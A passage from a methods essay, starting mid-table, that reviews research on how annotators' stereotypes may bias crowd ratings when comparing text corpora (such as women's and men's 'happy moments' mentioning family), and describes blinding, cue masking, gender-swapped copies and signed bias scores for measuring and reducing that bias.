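| Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003), first study | 24 | How long anger stays on a Black face | 0.46 |
| Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003), second study | 24 | How soon anger appears on a Black face | 0.42 |
| Hutchings and Haddock | 82 | How many angry ambiguous faces are Black | about 0.21 |
| Axt and colleagues, first study | over 1,100 | Whether angry faces are Black more often than happy ones | 0.17 |
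| Axt and colleagues, second study | over 1,600 | The same, with different faces | 0.10 |

Sample size may not be the only reason for the decline, since the tasks differ and the last study used a version of the IAT that covers only one group. Still, small studies tend to exaggerate effects, because researchers are more likely to notice and publish results large enough to be significant. The two large studies are the better guide, and they suggest that the relationship is real but weak.

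The large studies also contradict the earlier claim that only implicit measures predict these judgments. In the first large study, among people who took the IAT, stated attitudes correlated with judgments at 0.23, slightly higher than the IAT's 0.17. Axt and colleagues calculate that the first of the 2004 studies had only a 17 percent chance of detecting a correlation with stated attitudes as large as the largest they found, so its failure to find one was weak evidence that none existed. Each measure also predicted judgments when the analysis controlled for the other. People seem to be at least partly aware of the attitudes related to these judgments.

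### Who is biased, and how biased people are on average

In the first large study, the gap between angry and happy faces had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across people. With a correlation of 0.17, someone whose IAT score is one standard deviation above average would have a gap about 2.7 points larger than average, compared with the 25 extra points that the worked example needed for each text with a cue. The comparison is rough because faces are not texts, and because each person judged only 15 faces with each expression, which makes individual scores noisy and weakens the correlation. Still, the result does not support the idea that differences in IAT scores are associated with very large differences in ratings.

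A correlation is also weak evidence about the average, which V depends on. In both large studies, participants on average went against the stereotype, classifying happy faces as Black more often than angry ones (60.5 versus 59.1 percent in the first study and 55.3 versus 42.1 percent in the second). People with more negative attitudes to Black people leaned further towards the stereotype than others did, so a researcher who saw only the positive correlations might wrongly conclude that the group as a whole followed it.

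Conversely, V could be badly wrong even if IAT scores did not predict workers' mistakes. If every crowd worker linked women with family equally strongly, their scores would be identical, so they could not predict which workers made more mistakes. Yet the workers might all misread the dinner. IAT studies can support the idea that associations affect judgment, but they cannot show how far a crowd's average rating is from the truth. To measure that, researchers need items for which they know the right answer, or at least know that two groups should receive the same one.

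### Seeing links that the data do not contain

In experiments published in 1967 and 1969, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman found that clinicians and untrained students reported links between signs in psychological tests and patients' diagnoses, even though the data contained no such links. The false links tended to match what people already associated, such as suspicious patients and drawings with unusual eyes. Psychologists call this illusory correlation. It closely resembles the suspected error in the family finding, in which people expect a relationship and then report seeing it.

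People can also see such links between things they have never encountered before. Carraro, Negri and colleagues (2014), in *Implicit and Explicit Illusory Correlation as a Function of Political Ideology*, showed 123 Italian students 39 sentences about members of two invented groups. Eight of Group A's 26 members and four of Group B's 13 did something bad, which is 31 percent of each group. But the students' later estimates implied that 39 percent of Group A's behaviour and 59 percent of Group B's had been bad.

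The usual explanation is that the smaller group and the bad deeds were both rare, so the combination stood out. The students had no earlier beliefs about either group, so an existing stereotype cannot have changed what they saw. An IAT they took after reading the sentences showed that they had come to associate the smaller group with bad things. A false impression can therefore produce an implicit association as well as result from one.

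D5's rating task avoids much of this problem because workers don't have to remember 200 moments and estimate whether women or men mentioned family more often. The experiments on illusory correlation are a good reason not to have people compare two corpora by reading them and reporting an overall impression, but they provide less evidence that workers will misread individual texts.

### Annotators' stereotypes and their labels

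Two studies looked at people doing paid or survey-based labelling, which is much closer to D5 than watching animated faces is. Both measured stereotypes that participants stated openly, so neither can show that implicit associations were responsible.

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults to decide whether 56 social media posts were hate speech. The posts mentioned eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals, with seven posts for each group. Before labelling the posts, participants rated a typical member of each group on friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. The first three ratings formed a warmth score, and the intelligence rating served as the measure of competence.

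For each extra point of competence that participants attributed to a group on an eight-point scale, they labelled about 3 percent more posts about that group as hate speech, or about 23 percent more over the whole scale. If participants who gave a group the lowest competence rating labelled three of the seven posts about it as hateful, those who gave it the highest would label 3.7 on average. Perceived warmth had no significant effect. Each extra point of perceived competence also lowered the odds of disagreement between participants by about 25 percent.

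Stereotypes were thus related to how people labelled text, but something else may explain the relationship. Political views, for instance, could affect both how competent someone thinks immigrants are and what they regard as hate speech. There were no correct labels, so Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues could not tell whether people who respected a group saw too much hatred or the others saw too little. The researchers had also chosen posts that expert annotators disagreed on, and stereotypes might matter less for posts with an obvious answer. Finally, the stereotypes were about the group a post mentioned, whereas in the family example they are about the writer's own group.

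The researchers also trained a hate-speech classifier on experts' labels and found that its errors were related to stereotypes in ordinary language. This makes it more plausible that D5's automatic filter also picked up stereotypes, though not necessarily from the crowd workers' ratings.

In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023) showed 14 portraits to each of 98 online workers, with equal numbers of women and men and of seven ethnic groups. The workers estimated each person's income on a slider from low to high and rated how warm, competent, competitive and high in status the person seemed. Estimated income correlated with ratings of status (0.77) and competence (0.54), but was almost unrelated to ratings of warmth (0.05).

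The correlation of 0.77 shows that workers rated status and income consistently, and the two are nearly the same thing. A worker who thinks someone looks rich will probably rate that person high on both, whether because of ethnicity, a haircut or an expensive shirt, so the correlation does not show that a stereotype about a group caused either rating.

The differences between ethnic groups are more informative. The ethnicity of the person in the portrait strongly affected workers' income estimates, and the size and direction of the effect depended partly on the worker's own ethnicity. With only eight portraits per ethnic group, some of this effect could come from how those particular people looked. Haliburton and colleagues also did not know the people's true incomes, so they could not measure whose estimates were wrong or by how much.

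The sex of the person in the portrait affected ratings of warmth but had no significant effect on estimated income, even though raters might be expected to assume that men earn more. So a familiar stereotype about women and men doesn't necessarily affect every rating it could apply to. This is a reason for caution about the happy moments, where the suspicion of bias rests almost entirely on how common the association between women and family is.

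### When the text is clear

Most of the experiments that found an effect used material with no obvious answer, such as mildly dependent behaviour, faces of uncertain race or posts that had divided experts. People rely on stereotypes much less when they have good information about an individual. Rubinstein and Jussim (2025), in *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments ...*, cite a large meta-analysis of openly stated judgments. Highly relevant information about a person had an average effect of r = 0.71 on these judgments, compared with only 0.25 for the person's group, even when participants knew nothing else about the person.

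These averages apply to deliberate answers, like those crowd workers choose from D5's scale. Associations measured by the IAT are harder to change. Rubinstein and Jussim report that clear information about individuals sometimes reversed people's stereotyped associations with them and sometimes only weakened those associations. A rater might therefore still associate a woman with family after reading that she spent the evening alone, yet answer correctly.

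Mangels and Degner tested whether stereotypes affect the quick, unintended conclusions people draw from behaviour. Participants read a sentence, such as one saying that someone "picked up a stack of boxes like it was nothing", and then said whether a particular word had appeared in it. People are usually slower to reject "strong" than an unrelated word because they have already inferred that the person is strong. In some versions the person was a bodybuilder, and in others an old man. If stereotypes interfere, readers should be less likely to infer that the old man is strong.

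Mangels and Degner ran four experiments with 1,004 participants and found little sign that stereotypes changed what readers concluded from descriptions of behaviour. Readers drew the obvious conclusion in every experiment. In the third, their responses were delayed by 90 milliseconds when the behaviour fitted the stereotype and 45 when it contradicted it, as expected, but the effect was no longer significant when the procedure was repeated with 234 new participants. Mangels and Degner had planned all four experiments in advance, and their largest set had 33 descriptions of behaviour, compared with six to 14 in most earlier studies. They note that the classic findings mostly concern ambiguous behaviour, and they list a 2018 study by Rubinstein and colleagues among those in which people relied on stereotypes very little or not at all.

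Many happy moments are clear in this sense. "I finally managed to make 40 pushups" mentions no relatives, and few raters would answer "yes" because they thought a woman had written it. The share of unclear texts limits how much a stereotype can add to V. In the worked example, 320 of every 1,000 women's moments contain a cue to the writer's gender but do not mention family. If only a tenth of the 320 are open to misreading, raters could add at most 32 false "yes" answers, which would raise V by 0.032.

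For stereotypes alone to produce the full 0.08, at least a quarter of the 320 moments would have to be unclear if raters misread every unclear one, or half if they misread half of them. Whether a text "mentions" family is usually plain from the words, but whether it "shows concern for others" or "sounds confident" often depends on interpretation. Stereotypes probably have far more influence on ratings when the property needs interpretation, so the family finding may be a fairly mild example of the risk that Zhong and colleagues described.

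### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have shown that people who associate women more strongly with family are more likely to say that a woman's text mentions family when it doesn't. The experiments by Gawronski, Ehrenberg and colleagues studied the right kind of stereotype and measured it with an IAT, but their participants judged a person's traits. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had people label short texts, but measured stated beliefs, and the labels had no correct answers. Hugenberg and Bodenhausen used identical expressions for both groups, but studied race and faces. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to measure raters' associations between women and family with an IAT, then have them label texts that don't mention family and differ only in the cue to the writer's gender.

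Such a study could also find that the bias exists but is not implicit. Raters may know that they expect women to write about family. Axt and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility, since stated attitudes predicted judgments about as well as IAT scores did. Gawronski (2022) distinguishes a person's score on an implicit measure from implicit bias itself, defined as an unconscious effect of group cues on what people do. A high score does not prove that a cue has changed someone's ratings, and Gawronski (2019) notes that scores on such measures do not reflect bias alone.

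False "yes" answers have the same effect on the average whether or not the raters were aware of their expectations, so this awareness matters little to someone judging a reported V. Existing research makes it plausible that stereotypes added to the 0.08, particularly if many of the moments were unclear, but it provides no basis for estimating how much.

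## Designing the rating task and hiding group cues

Even when researchers cannot tell how much stereotypes add to a validity score, they can design the rating task to reduce that amount. In the worked example, the false V of 0.08 is the share of texts without family (0.80), times the share of these that carry a cue in Corpus A (0.40), times the effect of each cue (0.25). Clear questions, instructions and answer scales can weaken each cue's effect, and hiding cues reduces the number of texts that carry one.

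### One text or two whole sets

Researchers could show workers a batch of women's moments and a batch of men's and ask which batch mentions family more, instead of having them judge one text at a time, as in D5. This would be much cheaper. A person could read 50 moments from each corpus in ten minutes at 200 words a minute, the reading speed Zhong and colleagues assumed when they set workers' pay.

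But that question reveals the hypothesis, and someone who has forgotten most of the moments can answer it from a stereotype. People are also bad at comparing rates. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, told 119 people about a machine that has a light and gives electric shocks, then showed them 32 observations of it, only eight of them with the light off. Shocks occurred in three-quarters of the observations whether the light was on or off, so the light made no difference. Participants still tended to conclude that the light caused shocks. On average, they predicted 71.5 shocks in 100 further observations with the light on, but only 44.8 with it off.

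In a second experiment, the possible cause and the outcome were each present half of the time. Participants estimated both rates accurately but still saw a causal link, so poor memory was not the only problem. Ng and colleagues attribute this to participants failing to combine the two rates. Judging causes is harder than saying which of two rates is higher, so people comparing happy moments might do better.

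Rating texts separately avoids this problem, but some properties, such as "is formal", are matters of degree. A rater who sees a single text may not know how formal it must be to count. A pair of texts, one from each corpus, gives the rater something to compare. But pairs would be risky for mentions of family. If 20 percent of the texts in each corpus mention family, neither text does in 64 percent of random pairs. If raters had to choose and picked the woman's text in 55 percent of those pairs, they would create a false gap of 6.4 percentage points. Letting them answer "neither" would remove most of the pressure to choose.

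### Asking about words instead of impressions

A rater judges "is family-oriented" from an overall impression of the text, but judges "names a child, parent, sibling or spouse" by checking whether any of those people appear in it, by name or by relationship. D5's "mentions children or family" is somewhere between the two. The next table shows how a careful rater might answer the vague and strict questions for three invented moments, using D5's scores.

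| Invented text | "Is family-oriented" | "Names a child, parent, sibling or spouse" | Words that justify a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Found the perfect dress for Saturday, then cooked a huge dinner to celebrate." | Neutral or likely yes (0.50–0.75) | Certainly no (0) | None |
| "Spent the morning at the playground and came home covered in mud." | Likely yes (0.75) | Certainly no (0) | None |
| "My brother cancelled his visit, so I had the whole weekend to myself." | Likely no (0.25) | Certainly yes (1) | "My brother" |

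If the first writer had bought a tie instead of a dress, raters might lower their answer to the vague question to "likely no", but their answer to the strict question would still be "certainly no". If the strict wording cut a cue's effect from 25 points to 5, the false V in the worked example would fall from 0.08 to 0.016.

The strict question also tests a different hypothesis. It counts the third text, whose writer seems glad to be rid of a relative, but not "The whole family came over" or a moment about a grandmother. The choice of relatives can also create a difference between women and men. If women tended to write "my family" where men wrote "my wife", the strict question would miss more of the women's mentions. Researchers should settle the list of relatives before they see any ratings. If they find that women "name close relatives more often", they should report it in those words and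 not as a claim about who is more family-oriented.

One reason to pay people to judge even a property this literal is that they handle exceptions better than a keyword search does. "My baby finally passed its inspection" is probably about a car, and "the kids next door" are children but not the writer's. The instructions should state whether other people's children count.

Even two reasonable ways of asking can produce different labels. Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, had crowd workers judge how 1,200 pairs of neighbouring sentences were related, for example as cause and result. In one version, workers inserted a linking word such as "consequently". In the other, they wrote a question about one sentence that the other sentence answered. Ten workers labelled each pair in each version, and each version pushed them towards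 certain kinds of relation. Different people worked on the two versions, so some of the difference may come from the workers, but neither version looks like a leading question. A researcher asking raters about family could take a similar precaution by using two differently worded questions about the same texts, since a difference that appears with only one wording is weak support for a broad claim.

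### Making raters mark the evidence

The researcher could also require raters to highlight the words that justify each "yes". In the text about the dress and the dinner, they would find no mention of a relative to highlight, which might make them reconsider. If they highlighted "huge dinner" anyway, the researcher would see the mistake and could reject the answer. Whoever reviews the highlights should not know which corpus a text came from, because their own expectations could affect which answers they reject.

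Requiring evidence can add a lot of work. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Mechanical Turk workers gave a yes-or-no label, stated how confident they were and wrote a short explanation. The researchers read every submission and rejected 1,163 of 2,363 (49.2 percent), often because they lacked a meaningful explanation or contained obvious copying and pasting. Approved answers took three minutes on average, whereas reading a happy moment takes about six seconds. Highlighting is quicker than writing, and a program can check whether the highlighted words mention a relative.

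Raters can also highlight text carelessly. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes Mechanical Turk workers who marked only the first words of a text, marked words at random or missed plainly important ones. Some workers with Amazon's "master" qualification also did consistently poor work. Careless highlights are easy to spot for a property like "names a sibling" but much harder to spot for "sounds confident", where almost any phrase might count as evidence.

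If only a "yes" requires highlighting, "no" becomes the faster answer, and workers paid a fixed amount per text have a reason to prefer it. They would then miss real mentions. In the worked example, with a false-positive rate of 2 percent in both corpora, a fall in sensitivity from 95 to 75 percent would shrink the measured difference from 0.093 to 0.073 when the true difference is 0.10. To avoid this, the researcher can ask workers to highlight every person in the text before they answer, so that both answers take the same effort.

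### Instructions against the halo effect

In D5's instructions, workers see the text "The airline staff was really nice! Enjoyable flight." and judge whether it mentions that the breakfast was good. The correct answer is "certainly no", because the text praises the flight without mentioning breakfast. In another example, a reviewer hates a paper's logic but admires its use of language, so the correct answer to whether the text appreciates the writing style is "certainly yes". These examples teach workers not to infer the answer about a specific detail from the text's overall tone.

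A third example is less helpful. Its text is about watching the sun set, and the property is "mentions a natural scene". The answer, "Certainly yes", is sensible, but the explanation is that a sunset is "nature-related". A worker could easily use the same reasoning to decide that a huge dinner is family-related. A safer explanation would be that a sunset is itself a natural scene.

The breakfast example also concerns an inference from one part of a text to another, whereas workers who rely on a stereotype use the writer's group to infer something missing from the text. Workers who avoid the first mistake may still make the second. An example about a woman and her family would address the second mistake directly but would also reveal the hypothesis, so the researcher can use another group and topic instead. For the property "mentions sport", the text might be "Had the guys over and we stayed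 up far too late", with the explanation that the men may have watched a match but the text does not mention one.

Zhong and colleagues included the breakfast example as a precaution and did not measure how well it worked. Some evidence suggests that instructions can affect this kind of bias. Pyatkin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jakobsen and colleagues in which people labelled arguments, and the differences between social groups of annotators varied widely in size depending on the guidelines. Instructions can also explicitly warn workers about stereotypes, although that is closer to training them than to defining the task.

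### The answer scale

Ng and colleagues compared two answer scales. Some participants rated the light on a one-directional scale, from "has no effect on shock" (0) to "definitely causes shock" (100). The others used a two-directional scale that also extended to "definitely prevents shock" (−100). The correct answer was 0 on both, but the average rating was 56.8 on the one-directional scale and 39.3 on the two-directional one. The one-directional scale exaggerated the illusion, although much of it remained on the two-directional scale.

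Ng and colleagues suggest two reasons. A one-directional scale cuts off mistakes below zero, which would otherwise balance some of those above it. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and the correct answer here was at one end. Anyone who does ask raters to compare whole corpora should therefore let them answer that men mention family more, rather than asking only how much more women do.

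D5's scale has to be one-directional because a single text cannot do the opposite of mentioning family. The correct answer for most texts is "certainly no", which is at the end of the scale. Workers who avoid the end will choose "likely no" instead, which adds 0.25 to the score. This creates a false difference if a dress makes workers hesitate more often than a tie does.

When a cue moves a worker up one step on D5's scale, the score always rises by 0.25. With a yes-or-no question, the same shift usually has no effect, but it adds a full point if it tips the worker from "no" to "yes", so neither format is always safer. The researcher can collect graded answers and calculate V twice, once with the full scale and once counting only "certainly yes". If the difference disappears in the second calculation, it came from texts that workers were unsure about.

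D5 counts "neutral", the middle of the scale, as half a mention of family. If workers chose it for 10 percent of women's texts and 2 percent of men's when the correct answer was "certainly no", V would rise by 0.04. When the property is about what a text mentions, the researcher can prevent this by instructing workers to answer "no" if the text does not mention it. Workers would then need "confusing" only for texts they cannot understand. The researcher can leave those texts out of the average and report how many there were in each corpus.

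### Hiding the corpora and the hypothesis

Some forms of blinding take almost no effort. The researcher should hide the names of the corpora, as D5 does, and also shuffle the two corpora together so that each worker rates texts from both. If one worker rated only women's moments and a more generous worker rated only men's, the difference between the workers would look like a difference between the corpora.

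Hiding the hypothesis takes more thought. A worker who answers the same question about family a hundred times, and notices that some writers are women and some are men, may guess what the researcher is comparing. Mixing in unrelated questions, such as whether a text mentions food or an animal, makes the purpose harder to guess but adds to the cost. The instructions should not reveal the purpose either. One of D5's examples uses the property "is better than group B" to illustrate a confusing question, so workers can tell that the researcher is comparing groups, though not which ones.

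Zhong and colleagues took a similar precaution when three of them rated how relevant 400 hypotheses were to users' goals. The raters did not know which hypotheses came from prompts that included the goal. Because they had built the system, they might otherwise have favoured its newer version.

### How much blinding matters

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) measured how much authorship labels affect readers' judgments of literary style. In the experiment, 556 people read pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched a given style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a minor incident in 99 ways, and the other was GPT-4's attempt at the same style. People chose the AI's passage 55.3 percent of the time without labels, 47.8 percent with correct labels, and 61.5 percent with the labels swapped. The passages were the same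 throughout, so the labels alone account for the 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels. For thirteen language models doing the same task, the difference was 34.3 points.

This is good evidence for hiding labels, but it concerns beliefs about human and AI authors, not social stereotypes. The human label also named Queneau, so some readers may have been deferring to a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels and found a similar effect, but only in language models. Choosing the better imitation of a style is also more subjective than finding a relative in a text.

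Medicine has much more experience with blinding, because doctors who know which patients received a new treatment may judge those patients more favourably. Researchers measure this effect with odds ratios, which in these studies compare the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. Researchers divide the odds ratio from unblinded assessors by the one from blinded assessors, and a result below 1 means the unblinded assessors were more favourable to the treatment.

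Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. The ratio of the unblinded assessors' odds ratio to the blinded assessors' was 0.64 on average, so a treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 according to blinded assessors would have one of 0.51 according to unblinded assessors. In the typical trial, correcting the judgments of 3 percent of patients would have removed the bias. Where the data allowed a comparison, the two kinds of assessor typically agreed on 78 percent of patients. Similarly, in the worked example, the 80 extra false "yes" ratings in Corpus A make up only 4 percent of the 2,000 texts. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, extended the analysis to 66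 trials and found a ratio of 0.71.

However, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no average effect. They compared trials with blinded assessors to trials of similar treatments without them, and the ratio was 1.01. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) had reported the same figure for comparisons between trials, but it combined subjective and objective outcomes. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of both kinds.

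| Review | Comparison | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Both kinds of assessor in the same trial | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Salazar and colleagues | Both kinds of assessor in the same trial | 66 | 0.71 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Both kinds of assessor in the same trial | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
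| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

Trials with blinded assessors differ from other trials in many ways, and these differences can create or hide an effect. For example, Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely both to use blinding and to find large benefits, which would make the lack of blinding look harmless. Their interval also includes a 14 percent exaggeration. Pitre and colleagues report a ratio of 1.04 after adjusting for other differences between trials, but it comes from a single study. That study has the same number of trials as that of Moustgaard and colleagues and is almost certainly the same one, so the ratio adds no independent support.

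Comparisons within a trial avoid this problem because the patients are the same. They are also closer to a rating study, in which blinded and unblinded raters could judge the same texts. These comparisons suggest that blinding matters when an outcome requires judgment. Moustgaard and colleagues, who were surprised by their own result, still recommend keeping blinding, and Salazar and colleagues advise blinding assessors whenever possible.

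The size of the effect may not carry over to crowd workers. A doctor may hope that a new treatment works, whereas a worker has nothing to gain if women write more about family. But Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no significant link between how involved assessors were in a trial and how biased their judgments were, so this difference may matter less than it seems. They found a stronger average bias for highly subjective outcomes (0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93). That gap could be due to chance, but it fits the case for asking raters about words instead of impressions.

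### Masking cues in the text

Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which the evidence itself had clearly unblinded the assessors, as when an X-ray showed ceramic from the new treatment. Excluding every text with a gender cue would remove a large and unrepresentative part of both corpora. A researcher can instead mask the cues, for example by changing "dress" and "tie" to "outfit".

If masking reduced the share of cued texts in Corpus A from 40 to 10 percent, the false-positive rate in that corpus would fall from 12 to 4.5 percent. The rate in Corpus B would stay at 2 percent, so the false V would fall from 0.08 to 0.02 (0.80 × 0.025). This assumes that the remaining cues are no stronger than those removed. Obvious words are the easiest to replace, and a moment about a bridal shower may still suggest a woman after every gendered word has gone. To check for remaining cues, the researcher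 can ask other people to guess the writers' gender from the masked texts, and then use swapped texts to measure how much any such cues affect the ratings.

Masking works badly when a cue, such as "my husband", is also evidence for the property. Deleting it removes the evidence for a correct "yes", and deleting such words from both corpora can still bias the comparison. Suppose women and men each mention family in 20 percent of their moments, but a husband is the only relative mentioned in 6 percent of the women's moments and a wife is the only relative mentioned in 10 percent of the men's. Without those words, 14 percent of the women's moments and 10 percent of the men's would still mention family. The masking would make perfect raters report a V of 0.04 instead of 0.

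A visible gap is no better, since a rater who reads "I had dinner with my [removed]" will probably guess that the missing word names a relative. Changing "husband" and "wife" to "spouse" keeps the evidence and hides the writer's sex, provided the rater assumes nothing about whom women and men marry. But some mentions have no neutral equivalent. If "I felt the baby kick for the first time today" became "the baby kicked today", most readers would still picture a pregnant woman, and a version vague enough to prevent that might no longer mention a child.

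Researchers can avoid much of this loss by working in two stages. They first search the original texts for words such as "husband", "son" and "mother", and count a text as a mention of family once they confirm that the word refers to a relative. They then mask the remaining texts and give only those to raters. Changing "dress" to "outfit" in these texts removes a group cue without removing a mention of family. The raters mainly look for relatives that the search missed, such as "the twins" or "our little one".

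## Measuring rater bias within a study and correcting for it

Masking and careful instructions reduce rater bias but don't show how much remains. To measure the remaining bias, researchers can give raters additional texts whose scores should compare in a known way. The most useful are swapped texts, which are copies with only the group cues changed. An unbiased rater should give each copy the same score as its original.

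### Changing the cue and nothing else

A swapped version of the earlier example would read "Found the perfect tie for Saturday, then cooked a huge dinner to celebrate." Neither version mentions a relative. The researcher only needs to know that the right answer is the same for both versions, not what that answer is. Swapping also avoids the main problem with masking, because it keeps a mention of family when there is one. For example, "I had dinner with my husband" becomes "I had dinner with my wife."

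Different raters should judge the two versions of each text, since someone who remembers the first version will recognise the second and probably repeat their answer. One way to arrange this is to split the raters at random into two halves. One half rates the odd-numbered texts as written and the even-numbered ones swapped, and the other half does the reverse. Nobody rates both versions of the same text, and if one half is more generous, it raises the ratings of originals and swapped copies alike.

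For each text, the researcher subtracts the swapped copy's rating from the original's, then averages these differences, keeping their signs. In the worked example, raters report family in 28.6 percent of the women's moments as written. If cues to a male writer have no effect of their own, raters report it in 20.6 percent after the swap. The average difference is 0.08, so the cue accounts for all of V.

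The calculation also works when the cue explains only part of the result:

V = (A as written − A swapped) + (A swapped − B as written)

The first bracket is the cue's contribution, and the second is the difference that remains when both corpora appear to be by men. If the swapped women's moments had averaged 0.25, the cue would account for 0.036 of the difference, leaving 0.044. That remainder could still include some bias, because a swap changes only the cues the researcher notices.

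### How many pairs a study needs

The standard error of the average difference is s ÷ √n, where n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose s is 0.4. With 100 pairs the standard error is 0.04, so an average difference of 0.08 has a z of 2. With 300 pairs the standard error is 0.023 and z is about 3.5. A z of 2 barely passes the usual two-sided 5 percent threshold, and results vary from sample to sample, so about half of all studies with 100 pairs would miss a true bias of 0.08, compared with 7 percent of studies with 300 pairs.

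An s of 0.4 is slightly cautious for the worked example, where a single yes-or-no rating of each version would give about 0.35. A researcher with money for more ratings should usually spend it on new texts. With 600 ratings, 300 texts rated once in each version would give a z of about 4.0, while 100 texts rated three times in each version would give about 3.6. The gap is larger if the same texts mislead every rater.

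Sampling only texts that have a cue to swap is even more efficient. In the worked example, 320 of every 1,000 women's moments carry a cue but do not mention family, and the cue raises the ratings of these moments by 0.25 on average. A hundred pairs from this group would give a z above 5. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.32 gives the contribution to V, again 0.08, provided the cue does not affect ratings of the moments that do mention family.

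If the swap makes no significant difference, the researcher should report how large a bias the data could have missed. Thebault-Spieker, Kluver and colleagues (2017) did this for four experiments with similar logic in *Simulation Experiments On (The Absence of) Ratings Bias in Reputation Systems*. Mechanical Turk workers saw a piece of freelance work, such as a critique of a student's essay, with details that suggested the freelancer's race or gender, and gave the work a star rating. The researchers also made a poor version of each critique by deleting the middle sentences of its paragraphs. Workers consistently rated the poor versions lower, so they were evidently paying attention, but their ratings showed no significant bias by race or gender.

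A further analysis put the likely upper limit on any bias at 0.2 stars on a five-star scale. The scale spans four points, from one star to five, so 0.2 stars is 5 percent of the range, or 0.05 on D5's scale from 0 to 1. A bias that size would be small in most settings, but it is more than half of a V of 0.08. Even these careful experiments would therefore not have been precise enough to rule out bias as the source of much of the family finding. Judging an essay critique is also a different task from looking for relatives in a happy moment.

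### Swaps that sound wrong or change the meaning

Replacing words from a list often produces poor rewrites. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, rewrote online comments to remove references to a religious or sexual minority. They counted a rewrite as good only if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label as the original and had a similar meaning. Word replacement produced good rewrites for 84.5 percent of 200 comments about Islam. It did so for half of the comments about Judaism, half of those about sexual orientation and 35 percent of those about transgender people, though each of these samples had only 20 comments. Deleting the words worked for 33 percent of the comments about Islam.

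Some failures were subtle. Changing "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes" (athletes who are not transgender) gives a fluent phrase, but people rarely use it except when discussing transgender issues. Fryer and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments, with good results for 62 percent of those about Islam. That model dates from 2022. Current models would probably do much better, but someone should still check every copy.

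Happy moments have similar problems. "My boyfriend proposed to me at the lake" becomes "My girlfriend proposed to me at the lake", which is fluent but less common, so a rater may think longer about the couple. "Had my first prenatal checkup" has no male version. Researchers have to leave such moments out and should report how many they left out, because these may be the moments that most strongly suggest both a woman and a family.

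People other than the raters can check the copies against the four criteria of Fryer and colleagues, except that each copy should now suggest a writer of the other sex. They should do this before anyone rates the texts, because a researcher who discards awkward copies after seeing the results could easily discard the ones that gave inconvenient results.

Swapping texts from both corpora helps remove the effect of any remaining awkwardness. Suppose a cue to a female writer raises ratings by 0.08, and awkward wording raises the ratings of all swapped copies by 0.02. For the women's moments, the original would be rated only 0.06 higher than the copy. For the men's moments, where the copy suggests a woman, the copy would be rated 0.10 higher than the original. The average is 0.08, the true effect of the cue. This works only if the copies are equally awkward in both directions and the cues are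 equally strong, so the researcher should report both figures as well as their average.

*Counter-GAP* (2023) includes a similar check in a test of how language models interpret gendered pronouns. The models were about equally accurate on the original texts and the gender-swapped copies, which suggests the copies were no harder to understand.

### Scoring each worker

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries*, proposed scoring individual workers using pairs of nearly identical queries. In their example, a worker reads a short profile of a man convicted of burglary and rates how likely he is to commit another crime within two years, on a scale from 1 to 5. Later the worker rates the same profile with "Black" changed to "White". The worker's bias score is the average absolute difference between the two ratings across all pairs.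 A score of zero means no bias, and researchers could exclude workers who score above a threshold.

The proposal's extra profiles look like the rest of the task, so workers are less likely to realise they are being tested than if they filled in a questionnaire about prejudice. The proposal also requires no correct answers, so it needs no experts whose own biases could affect the result. But the same worker has to see both versions of a profile. To disguise the repetition, Ghai and colleagues suggest placing the two far apart and changing minor details, so the man's name also changes and his age goes from 44 to 43. Each of these changes could slightly alter the rating.

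The absolute difference is a more serious problem because it treats every change of answer as bias, and people often change their answers for no particular reason. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotators, cites a 2025 study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. The next table shows three invented workers who each give yes-or-no answers to 200 pairs. The signed score counts a "yes" for only the woman's version as +1 and a "yes" for only the man's version as −1.

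| Worker | "Yes" for woman's version only | "Yes" for man's version only | Same answer | Absolute score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless but unbiased | 25 | 25 | 150 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Careful but biased | 16 | 0 | 184 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Careless and biased | 33 | 17 | 150 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The absolute score makes the careless but unbiased worker look three times as biased as the careful but biased one. A researcher who excluded everyone scoring above 0.10 would keep only the careful worker, whose answers would add 0.08 to V. The signed score ranks the two workers correctly because random changes go in both directions and cancel out.

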